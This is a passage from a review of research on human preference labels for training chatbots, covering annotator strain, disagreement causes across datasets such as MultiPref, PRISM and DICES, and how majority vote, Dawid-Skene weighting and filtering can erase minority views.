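Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged strain could push many annotators' preferences in the same direction. They suspect that distressed annotators favour answers that comfort and validate the user immediately. If f is the share of labels made under strain and δ is how far strain shifts the chance of choosing one answer, then:

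observed preference = preference without strain + f × δ

If strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the chance of choosing one response by 15 percentage points in those labels, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, a gap of about 0.12 in Bradley-Terry scores. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, because the shift is part of the average.

Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1. A standard formula for clustered surveys then gives:

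effective sample size = 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured how common psychological strain is among annotators, how it affects their choices or how strongly their judgements are correlated. Most of the public evidence of strain that they cite comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot answers.

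They offer five predictions. The most direct is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows with their exposure to distressing material, but testing this would require companies' private records. Their planned pilot study would compare three versions of a publicly available model to see whether measures of emotional style are reliable. It could not show that annotators' strain caused any difference between the versions. For now, even the direction of the effect is a guess, since an exhausted annotator might just prefer the shorter answer.

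### Paying for careful work

Developers can try to counter these pressures by checking annotators' work and linking pay to the results. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this with a simple model in which an annotator either judges a pair carefully or picks at random. They compare two ways to estimate how often she is careful: having an expert label some of the same pairs, and giving her some pairs twice.

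Expert checks work poorly when reasonable people disagree. If a fully careful annotator would match the expert on 60% of pairs, someone who tosses a coin on a fifth of the pairs would match on 58%, a difference that is very hard to detect. Liu and colleagues estimate that reliable expert checks would require about 100 to 500 pairs per annotator on three of the four datasets they examined.

Repeated pairs look much more efficient if careful people rarely change their minds. If a careful annotator repeats her choice 95% of the time, the one who tosses a coin on a fifth of the pairs repeats hers 86% of the time. Liu and colleagues consider how to base pay on such results. If pay rises steadily with the annotator's score on n checked pairs, the company's loss from being unable to observe care directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, the loss shrinks more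 slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

These results assume that a careful annotator's choices are stable. If even careful annotators repeat their choices only 68% of the time, as in the three-day retest, the annotator who sometimes tosses a coin would score about 64%. The difference between them would fall from 9 points to less than 4, and a strict threshold would penalise people who are honestly undecided. Paying for consistency also rewards annotators who follow simple rules. Someone who always picks the longer answer would earn the full bonus without reading either one.

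### When annotators use AI

Annotators who are short of time can also ask a chatbot to do the task. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from online workers had seen answers they believed a language model had written. The true figure may be higher, because more experienced researchers reported this more often. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions.

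Neither figure measures how often annotators use AI for comparisons, which are less work than writing. That use would be harder to detect, because the researchers' most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, and choosing "A" or "B" involves no writing. OpenAI dismissed contractors for using a chatbot, which confirms that professional annotators do this too, but not how often.

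Some projects appear to allow AI assistance. The guidelines for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, mentioned using language models. The effect of such help depends partly on the annotator. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI system had suggested for tables of emissions data. Those who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate overall because they corrected more of its mistakes.

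Emissions tables have right answers, so the researchers could count the mistakes. If an annotator accepts without thinking an AI system's suggestion that the more tactful of two replies is better, there is no error to count. Her labels no longer record her own preference, yet they may become more consistent, because the system is likely to make similar suggestions each time.

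## What annotators disagree about

Annotators can disagree with each other even when each one is consistent in their own choices. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in two large collections of chatbot comparisons. Most were about the length or look of an answer, or the meaning of a vague request. Moral and political disagreement hardly appears in the study, so evidence on it has to come from datasets that researchers built to study it.

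### Two datasets with every label kept

Most public datasets give only a single label for each comparison, which hides disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for two datasets with help from their creators. MultiPref, one of the two, has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair, picked the better answer or called a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. All 189 annotators came from Prolific.

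HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of answers. Three to five annotators, from a pool of roughly 1,000 in the United States supplied by Scale AI, scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between the two answers' scores, treating a gap of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement.

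The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. This held for 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Overall agreement was low. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

The gap between 39% and 24% may partly reflect how the two projects collected labels. An annotator who gives both answers a 4 produces a tie in HelpSteer2, even if she would have picked a winner in a direct comparison. The number of annotators also matters, since each additional annotator adds a chance of disagreement.

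### Ten causes

Zhang and colleagues read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of the researchers then separately classified 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The table gives the share of contested pairs with each cause. Many pairs had more than one cause, so each column adds up to about 160%.

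| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague task | Request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
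| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One vague request told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's qualities in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. In a dispute over length, two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift ran to 356 and 53 words. In a dispute over refusal, one answer declined to suggest ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and the other called the question fascinating and engaged with it. Errors were the issue in a math question about how to find a generator of a group, where the two answers named different algorithms, neither of which finds a generator on its own.

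Earlier research found that annotators favour longer answers on average, but the figures for length indicate that many individuals don't. A reward model that learns "longer is better" has learned only the preference of a majority.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank go a little further, citing the study as evidence that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the contested cases. But the study's error category covers mistakes in the *answers*, which some annotators noticed and others missed or forgave, and no category covers misclicks or bored guesses. Zhang and colleagues also inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. If an annotator had chosen at random between the two necklace answers, they could have recorded her label as a preference about length. The study therefore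 shows that most contested pairs offered a sensible reason to disagree, but not that annotators acted on it.

### How reward models score contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset, starting from a small Llama 3 model. They trained some on only the majority's choice and others on every individual label. The table shows the Bradley-Terry models' average confidence on at least 500 unseen pairs per dataset, measured as the probability they gave to the answer they scored higher. A value of 50% would mean no preference.

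| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Contested | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was most confident where annotators significantly preferred different responses. Training on every label lowered confidence everywhere, but it was still almost the same for contested pairs (66.3%) as for pairs annotators agreed on (66.9%).

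A Bradley-Terry model should predict 75% when three out of four annotators prefer an answer, so a confidence of 66% on a contested pair can be reasonable. The failure is easier to see on agreed pairs, where nobody preferred the other answer and the prediction should be close to 100%. The results for HelpSteer2 are milder. The model trained on all labels was 4 points less confident on contested pairs than on agreed ones, which is still a small difference between near-unanimity and open disagreement.

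The researchers also tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores could signal disagreement. If it did, a randomly chosen pair that annotators strongly contested would usually have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. With the researchers' own single-score models, this happened 44 to 49% of the time, slightly less often than by chance. The figures for two much larger public reward models on MultiPref were 49% and 40%, so the Llama model's small size probably doesn't explain the result. Models that predicted a spread of opinion as well as an average reached 58 to 65%, which means that the texts contain some clues about which answers will divide people.

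AI judges also picked winners where annotators disagreed. A language model that could declare a tie instead chose a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on. When annotators were split between an answer that complied and one that refused, it favoured compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. On vague requests, an AI judge scored answers that covered several readings 8.5 out of 10 on average, and clarifying questions 6.9. A developer who replaces annotators with such a judge gets a consistent policy on these disputes without choosing it.

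### Style and values

Style accounts for about half of the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues recorded in MultiPref and two thirds of those in HelpSteer2. The category closest to values is disagreement about safety and refusals. Excluding refusals based on the model's abilities, it makes up a quarter of the recorded causes in MultiPref but under 3% in HelpSteer2. The prompts probably explain the difference, because MultiPref includes some of the provocative ones from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

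Even that quarter is partly about tone. When both answers were refusals, annotators might have agreed that the model should refuse and disagreed only about how bluntly it should correct the user. None of the ten categories is specifically about moral or political views. The study is therefore strong evidence that annotators differ in their tastes, but rather weak evidence that their values differ.

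When a developer sides with the majority of annotators, it does less harm if they disagree about formatting than if they disagree about whether the model should answer a question at all. A user who dislikes bullet points can ask for paragraphs, but someone who thinks the model was wrong to answer a question, or wrong to refuse it, can't fix that by asking for a different format.

PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found that people scored identical answers differently, was designed to bring out disagreements about values. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. Most held six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. The researchers told the models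 to keep replies to at most 50 words so that length would affect the ratings less.

Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were in a language model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 out of 100. Matching the user's values averaged 54, with scores spread widely on both sides, so participants disagreed even about whether a model should try to do this.

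Kirk and colleagues report that participants' ratings of actual replies also differed when they had asked the same question, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Length, formatting and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in scores across the dataset. The other 94% reflects model quality, topic and how each person used the slider, as well as values. Still, the small share explained by style and refusals suggests that the stylistic disputes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are a poor guide to what divides people on contested subjects.

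### Groups and individuals

If disagreements about values followed social groups closely, a developer could capture most of them by recruiting a balanced pool of annotators. PRISM offers some evidence that disagreements do follow groups. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. However, rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied widely, and people with different backgrounds tended to raise different topics. Kirk and colleagues leave it to later work to separate the participant's influence from that of the model and the conversation.

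*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of topics because its annotators rated the same material. In the first set, 123 people in the United States judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and the researchers kept the ratings of 104 people after removing careless work. A second set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings per conversation, from annotators in the United States and India. In both sets, people had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply.

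In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black annotators, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% among White annotators. Those groups had only 23 and 25 members, and the researchers picked the example to illustrate their point. Still, a majority vote among White annotators alone would probably have accepted the reply.

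The company's own safety experts were stricter than the annotators. They disagreed with the annotators' majority on 34% of the 350 conversations, including 30% that the experts rated unsafe and the majority rated safe. A developer who screened annotators by their agreement with such experts would have selected the stricter annotators.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, tried to measure the influence of group membership across about 100,000 DICES ratings. They used a multilevel model, which gives each annotator and each conversation its own adjustment. In simplified form:

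rating = baseline + annotator + conversation + race, gender, age and education + error

A statistical model with only annotator and conversation terms accounted for 58.8% of the variation in ratings. Adding terms for demographics and project phase raised this to 60.4%, so knowing an annotator's background adds little to knowing how they usually rate.

Groups may explain more of the variation than the figure of less than 2% suggests, because an annotator's own adjustment already includes whatever she has in common with her group. Without the individual adjustments, the demographic terms and the phase together accounted for 28.1%, or 29.7% when the model allowed for combinations such as race and gender. But the phase was associated with the largest differences, and it reflects changes in both the annotators and the conversations. Demographic groups therefore account for less than 30% of the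 variation, perhaps far less.

Neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself. Some combinations did, with South Asian women more likely than White annotators to report a problem and East Asian women less likely. These averages are consistent with the lynching example, because a group can react strongly to a few conversations without being stricter overall.

*Who and What?*, by Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), found a similar pattern in labels for hateful and offensive posts. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no demographic trait or attitude had a clear effect of its own once the model allowed for differences between individual annotators and posts. A few effects depended on the post; for example, older annotators responded more strongly to hateful words than younger ones did. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found direct demographic effects, and Maurer and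 colleagues suggest this was because it lacked a separate term for each annotator. Without that term, 50 labels from one strict 60-year-old count as 50 pieces of evidence about 60-year-olds. Their own method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed weak group differences.

Other studies also find that group membership explains little of the disagreement. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, gender, income and politics explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. For posts about US elections, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that the strongest link was between an annotator's political ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation. The association was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to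 about 7% of the variation in that label.

Groups of annotators can differ widely even when most of the variation in labels comes from the items being labeled. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), 92% of the variation in labels for sexism came from differences between the tweets, yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. Averages can also hide who is worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were White, average satisfaction across the population was higher than with a representative group, but non-White participants were worse off.

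A demographically balanced pool is therefore worth having, especially for subjects like racial violence, but it won't capture most of the differences among annotators, because two people of the same age, race and gender can want different things from a chatbot.

### Why a few labels cannot separate the causes

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and groups the causes of disagreement under the item, the task and the annotator. An item may be ambiguous or lack context, like the PostgreSQL request. A task may have unclear instructions or a layout that changes people's answers. Annotators bring their own values and group experiences, but they also get tired and make mistakes. Some of these influences are systematic, so a model could learn them, and others are random.

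These sources of disagreement also interact. The PostgreSQL request would cause less trouble if the instructions told annotators to prefer an answer that stays in character. Xu and Jurgens accept that researchers sometimes can't separate the sources cleanly, and no single vote shows which source caused it. If two annotators prefer the long necklace answer and one prefers the short one, the developer sees only a two-to-one vote. The dissenter may always like brevity, may have pictured a user in a hurry, may have followed an instruction that the others overlooked, or may have clicked the wrong button.

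Separating these explanations takes different kinds of data:

| To find out whether | A developer needs |
|---|---|
| The item divides people | Many annotators judging the same item |
| An annotator has a general leaning | Many labels from her, linked to one identity |
| The task design changed the result | The same items under different instructions or layouts |
| Her reaction to this item was more than a slip | A second label from her on the same item |

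Two or three labels per item are too few even for the first row. If people are evenly divided about a pair, two annotators will still agree half the time, and three will be unanimous a quarter of the time. A split vote can just as easily suggest a difference between annotators where none exists. If every annotator chooses answer A 80% of the time and B otherwise, three of them will split on 48% of pairs, and four on 59%.

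Group differences are even harder to see. Three people drawn at random from the 104 who judged the lynching conversation would include both a Black and a White annotator only about a quarter of the time. In roughly one draw in five, all three would call the reply unsafe, and the developer would not see that a third of the full group had called it safe.

A few labels per item are still useful if each annotator judges many items and the developer records who gave each label. One of the datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed has only about four labels per post, but by combining thousands of posts they could estimate how strict each annotator was. Such estimates show general tendencies but can't explain why annotators disagreed about a particular pair, because with one label per person, a sincere reaction to that pair looks the same as a careless click.

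Adding more annotators doesn't settle whether a disagreement is sincere. Aroyo and colleagues had more than 100 ratings per conversation, and they acknowledge that they still need better ways to distinguish sincere disagreement from annotator error, poor task design and low-quality items.

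## Combining several annotators' labels into one

A developer who has three or more labels for the same pair of answers usually wants a single label to train on. Combining them into one is called aggregation. The common aggregation rules assume that every item has one right answer and that anyone who chose differently made a mistake. This assumption works well for questions like the correct dose of a drug, but on questions of tact or offence, the rules can erase a minority's view and make the labels look more certain than the annotators were.

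### When a majority beats its members

The simplest rule is majority vote. Suppose three annotators check whether an answer gives the correct dose, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Five such annotators would raise this to 83.7%. But if each annotator were right only 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right only 35.2% of the time.

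Majority voting helps less when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose a quarter of the answers are wrong but sound so confident that each annotator judges only 25% of them correctly, compared with 85% of the rest. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is now right only 74% of the time. Even a thousand annotators couldn't get past 75%, because most of them would misjudge each of the confident wrong answers.

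*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that annotators in OpenAI's early project on summaries agreed 72% of the time, and that using the most common choice of three raised agreement modestly, to 77%. When the project's researchers discussed comparisons with one another, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can correct a misreading that a vote would only override, although people may also give way to a persuasive colleague.

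When annotators disagree because they want different things, majority voting doesn't make the labels more accurate. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer a tactful answer and 30% prefer a blunt one. With one label per pair, the blunt answer wins 30% of the time. With a majority of three it wins 21.6% of the time, and with a majority of five, 16.3%. The arithmetic is the same as for the drug dose, but here voting removes minority preferences instead of mistakes. In Bradley-Terry scores, the tactful answer's lead grows from 0.85 to 1.29 and then to 1.64, although nobody's preference has become stronger. Adding annotators to each vote makes this distortion worse. If the minority view is concentrated in one social group, that group loses influence. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority voting can under-represent social groups in this way.

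### Weighting annotators by reliability

Majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the right labels and each annotator's error rates together:

1. Guess the right label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true and estimate how often each annotator makes each kind of error.
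3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

For a choice between two equally likely answers, where an annotator is right with probability p whichever answer is correct, the weight of her vote is:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

An annotator with a reliability of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, and one with a reliability of 0.6 gets 0.41. If the first chooses A and two annotators with a reliability of 0.6 choose B, A wins by 2.20 to 0.81. Under this method, the probability that A is right is 80%. A simple majority of these three annotators would be right 79% of the time. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time because it always follows the most reliable annotator.

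Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, compared the two rules on four sets of questions with known answers. With five labels per question, Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.9% on one set and from 89.4% to 92.9% on another. In both sets, some people had answered many questions about as accurately as random guessing would, and Dawid-Skene could give their labels less weight. On the other two sets, the rules' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

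Dawid-Skene needs enough labels to estimate each annotator's errors. With two labels per question on the first set, it did slightly worse than majority vote. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites studies in which majority vote also did better than such models when there were 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators.

### When a different standard counts as error

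Dawid-Skene doesn't use the true labels, so it measures annotators' reliability by their agreement with the method's own estimates of those labels, which start from what most annotators chose.

Suppose ten annotators judge the same 100 pairs of answers. Eight prefer tact and two prefer bluntness. The two standards favour the same answer in 60 pairs and opposite answers in the other 40. Each annotator applies their own standard correctly 90% of the time. On those 40 pairs, the eight nearly always outvote the two, so the method takes the tactful answer as correct.

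| Annotators | Match the estimated label on the 60 pairs | Match it on the 40 disputed pairs | Estimated reliability | Weight of each vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight who prefer tact | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Two who prefer bluntness | 90% | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The two annotators' share falls from 20% of the votes to less than 4% of the total weight. Someone who shared the majority's standard but chose at random on four fifths of the pairs would also get a reliability of 0.58. Like OpenAI's screening test, the method doesn't distinguish that person from a careful annotator who values bluntness. If the two standards conflicted on 60 of the 100 pairs, the minority's estimated reliability would be 0.42 and their weight would be negative. The method would then count their vote for one answer as evidence for the other.

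The full version of Dawid-Skene estimates a separate rate for each kind of error, which helps when labels have fixed meanings such as "offensive" and "acceptable". If one annotator often labels acceptable texts offensive, the method can adjust for this. But it still treats her stricter standard as a tendency to err, and corrects her labels towards the majority's standard.

Later variants still assume that each item has a right answer. MACE treats each label as either correct or spam, and learns which labels each annotator tends to choose when spamming. GLAD makes the chance of a correct label depend on the item's difficulty as well as the annotator's ability. It can therefore model an item that divides people over values as a hard question that many of them got wrong.

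Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether such scores single out careless annotators. They used DICES, the chatbot safety dataset with the lynching example, and a survey of online workers' opinions about their work. The datasets' creators had already flagged 19 of the 123 DICES annotators and 40 of the 207 survey respondents as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone by MACE, by average kappa with the other annotators, and by a third measure, CrowdTruth, then removed the lowest-ranked.

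On DICES, MACE and kappa identified spammers most accurately when removing only the bottom 2 to 4% of annotators. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% of annotators with any of the methods moved the average labels further from those of the genuine annotators, and the methods often discarded people who merely disagreed.

One reason is that these methods work best on annotators who click at random. Most of the real spammers looked like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. An annotator who always clicks the most common answer agrees with others fairly often, so a filter based on agreement may keep her and drop a thoughtful dissenter. These results come from only two datasets, and some of the spam flags could be wrong. Very few public datasets keep the spammers' responses, which makes the test hard to repeat.

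The same weighting can happen during training. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the annotator's reliability and the language model's current predictions to estimate the probability that each label is correct. Suppose the model gives the answer an annotator chose a 20% chance of being better. If her reliability is 0.9, the method estimates a 69% probability that her label is correct. If it is 0.58, as for the two annotators who prefer bluntness, the probability falls to 26%, and training on her label pushes the model mostly towards the answer she rejected.

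Cao and colleagues trained two small models on MultiPref, a dataset in which Zhang and colleagues had studied disagreement. Compared with ordinary DPO, the method raised the models' win rates on an automated test from 28.8% to 31.8% and from 36.7% to 41.1%. A language model judged the test, so the gains show that the trained models moved closer to that judge's standard. The method also gave low reliability estimates to a minority of annotators whose labels kept conflicting with the preferences the model was learning. The researchers call these annotators noisy, but they did not check whether they were careless or had different tastes. In a separate experiment, the researchers added noise to the labels, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the amount added. This is good evidence that the method can measure carelessness when carelessness is the only source of disagreement.

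### Dropping what people disagree about

Developers can also discard disagreement before they combine labels. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) did this when preparing the public version of the *HelpSteer2* dataset. If an answer's first three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators scored it. The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most. Scale AI removed annotations from people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently had low agreement with others. Finally, the researchers dropped about 10% of the samples because the scores still differed by more than 2 points. In total, roughly half of all annotations were excluded.

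Agreement on helpfulness rose from a kappa of 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.791. Some of this is real improvement, because the team also clarified its guidelines for difficult cases. But discarding labels that disagree raises kappa even without any such improvement. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always match, and a developer who kept only those three labels would report perfect agreement on every pair.

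Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), reports a kappa of 0.890, measured after similar filtering. It averages the three closest preferences and excludes a sample only if those three differ by more than 2 points. Suppose two annotators call the first answer much better and three call the second much better. The dataset keeps only the three matching votes and records a unanimous strong preference for the second answer. If one of those three annotators had called the first answer much better instead, the dataset would have recorded a unanimous strong preference for the first. The exclusion rule removes neither sample because it applies only to the three votes that were kept.

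Wang and colleagues explain that a large remaining disagreement suggests the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. Missing a factual error is a good reason to discard a label, but a developer may need people's differing views on a subjective question. The earlier HelpSteer2 paper set the 2-point limit partly because differences can come from individual preferences.

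Filtering out disagreements and close calls is common. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because the annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not reach a consensus. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs where the participant had called one answer much better. When the test also leaves out close calls, a high score doesn't show how a reward model handles them.

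The disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found in the unfiltered HelpSteer2 data were rarely about safety, so this filter probably removed few moral questions. The same rule applied to conversations about religion or racial violence would remove the questions on which people's values differ most. The reward model's scores on those questions would then depend on what it had learned from easier cases.

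Some results do favour filtering. A Llama 3 reward model trained on only about 10,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on a standard test, compared with 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's much larger HH-RLHF data. The answers being judged also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to filtering alone. Each pair in the test has one designated winner, so the score doesn't measure whether a model recognises that people are divided.

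Gooding and Mansoor tested the effect of agreement more directly by training reward models on four sets of 2,000 pairs from OpenAI's summary comparisons: the pairs with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture reflecting the whole dataset, and a random sample. The model trained on the mixture was the most accurate on unseen comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate. This makes sense because the majority's label carries very little information when votes are almost even.

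Filtering for agreement can also shift the balance between criteria, even if nobody disagrees about values. Scores from the model trained on high-agreement pairs correlated more strongly with experts' ratings of factual consistency than the mixed model's scores did (0.75 against 0.35), but less strongly with their ratings of relevance, meaning whether a summary picked out the important content (0.51 against 0.74). *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a project to make chatbots more engaging, also found that models trained on conflicting labels still did well on pairs with unanimous labels, which weakens the practical case for discarding the conflicting ones.

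### Hateful or merely offensive

Majority vote matters most when many items fall near a line that people draw in different places. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies one such line, between hate speech and offensive language, in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the posts. In the test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts (42.6%) were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

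Under majority vote, a post that two annotators call hateful and one calls offensive gets the same label as a post that all three call hateful. In one study, researchers trained three versions of BERT to see whether keeping more of the votes would help. The first learned only the majority's label. The second learned the proportions, so a two-to-one vote became 67% and 33%. The third learned to predict the labels of 106 annotators separately and averaged the predictions.

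| Trained on | Accuracy when annotators agreed | Accuracy on posts split between hateful and offensive | Average confidence when wrong on these split posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 59.5% | 71.0% |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 60.5% | 64.8% |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 55.3% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of the methods recovers what the majority vote discarded, and that developers should change how they collect labels. The confidence figures support part of this, since the model trained on majority labels was the most confident in its mistakes, as one would expect if those labels didn't show the annotators' disagreement.

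The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because the study scores models against the majority's label even on posts where annotators disagreed. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three of them split two to one, the majority says "hateful" only 60% of the time. A model that estimated these percentages perfectly would therefore match the label on 60% of such posts, about the same as the first two models did. So the drop from 80% to 60% may reflect how arbitrary the labels are, and the lower confidence of the other two models may be a success.

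The researchers' statistical test also doesn't directly show that disputes between "hateful" and "offensive" are more common than chance would produce. It compares how often annotators disagreed about posts in each category: 67.9% for offensive posts, 50.5% for hateful ones and 35.5% for normal ones. But "offensive" is the middle category, so its rate could include disputes with "normal" as well as with "hateful".

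The highlighted words are better evidence that annotators were applying different thresholds. In 58.2% of the cases where two annotators labeled a split post differently, both had highlighted at least half of the words that either one highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. Misreading can't easily explain this, although a hurried annotator could highlight an obvious slur and then click the wrong category.

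With only three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers could not separate cultural differences, personal differences and noise from one another. They used one dataset and one kind of small model, and they present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis. They suggest replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm from 1 to 5.

### When a finer scale is worth having

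A finer scale records more detail, but a developer gains little from it if the aggregation rule discards that detail. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) measured how much a better rule could recover. They had 39 people in Thailand each answer 1,020 questions on a scale from −5 to 5. The questions covered social attitudes, such as how comfortable people felt discussing politics with relatives at holiday gatherings.

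The researchers wanted to predict the whole spread of opinion, without assuming a right answer. They used answers from up to 18 people to predict how a separate group of 19 had answered. They compared two methods. The first was simple averaging, which adds up the answers and adjusts the result slightly towards the usual pattern. The second was a small neural network that learned how each person's answers related to the other group's.

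| Scale | People the network needed to match averaging over 18 |
|---|---|
| 2 points | About 17 |
| 5 points | About 10 |
| 11 points | About 8 |

With yes-or-no answers, the network had almost nothing to improve. Averaging estimates the share of people at or below each point on the scale by counting the answers on each side of that point. It ignores how far away each answer is and who gave it. A mild score from someone who usually scores harshly gives the network a lot of information. Under Dawid-Skene, an annotator can lose influence because her standard is unusual, but her consistency makes her answers more useful to the network.

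In RLHF, developers often discard most of what they record about the strength of a preference. Kagrecha and colleagues estimate that, in this setting, a developer could get equally good aggregated feedback on 10,000 polarising questions with 160,000 scores instead of 200,000, even after counting the data needed to train the network. They did not train a reward model to test this.

The design was also unusually favourable because the same people answered everything, so the network could learn each person's habits. Most microtasks go to a few people from a changing pool, and handling the missing answers would require a more complex network and perhaps more data. The 2-point and 5-point answers also came from simplifying the 11-point ones, and people might respond differently if they saw a shorter scale. The result supports using finer scales when a developer has a stable group of annotators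 and wants to know how opinion is spread, but it gives much less reason to do so when two or three people from a changing pool judge each item.

### Where one label is the right aim

For factual questions, developers should usually want a single label, because recording that a third of annotators believed the wrong dose would not make a model safer. Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability can help identify the correct label. In a simulation of sorting products into categories, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid-Skene recovered the true labels 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage fell to 3 to 3.5 points without annotators who deliberately gave wrong answers.

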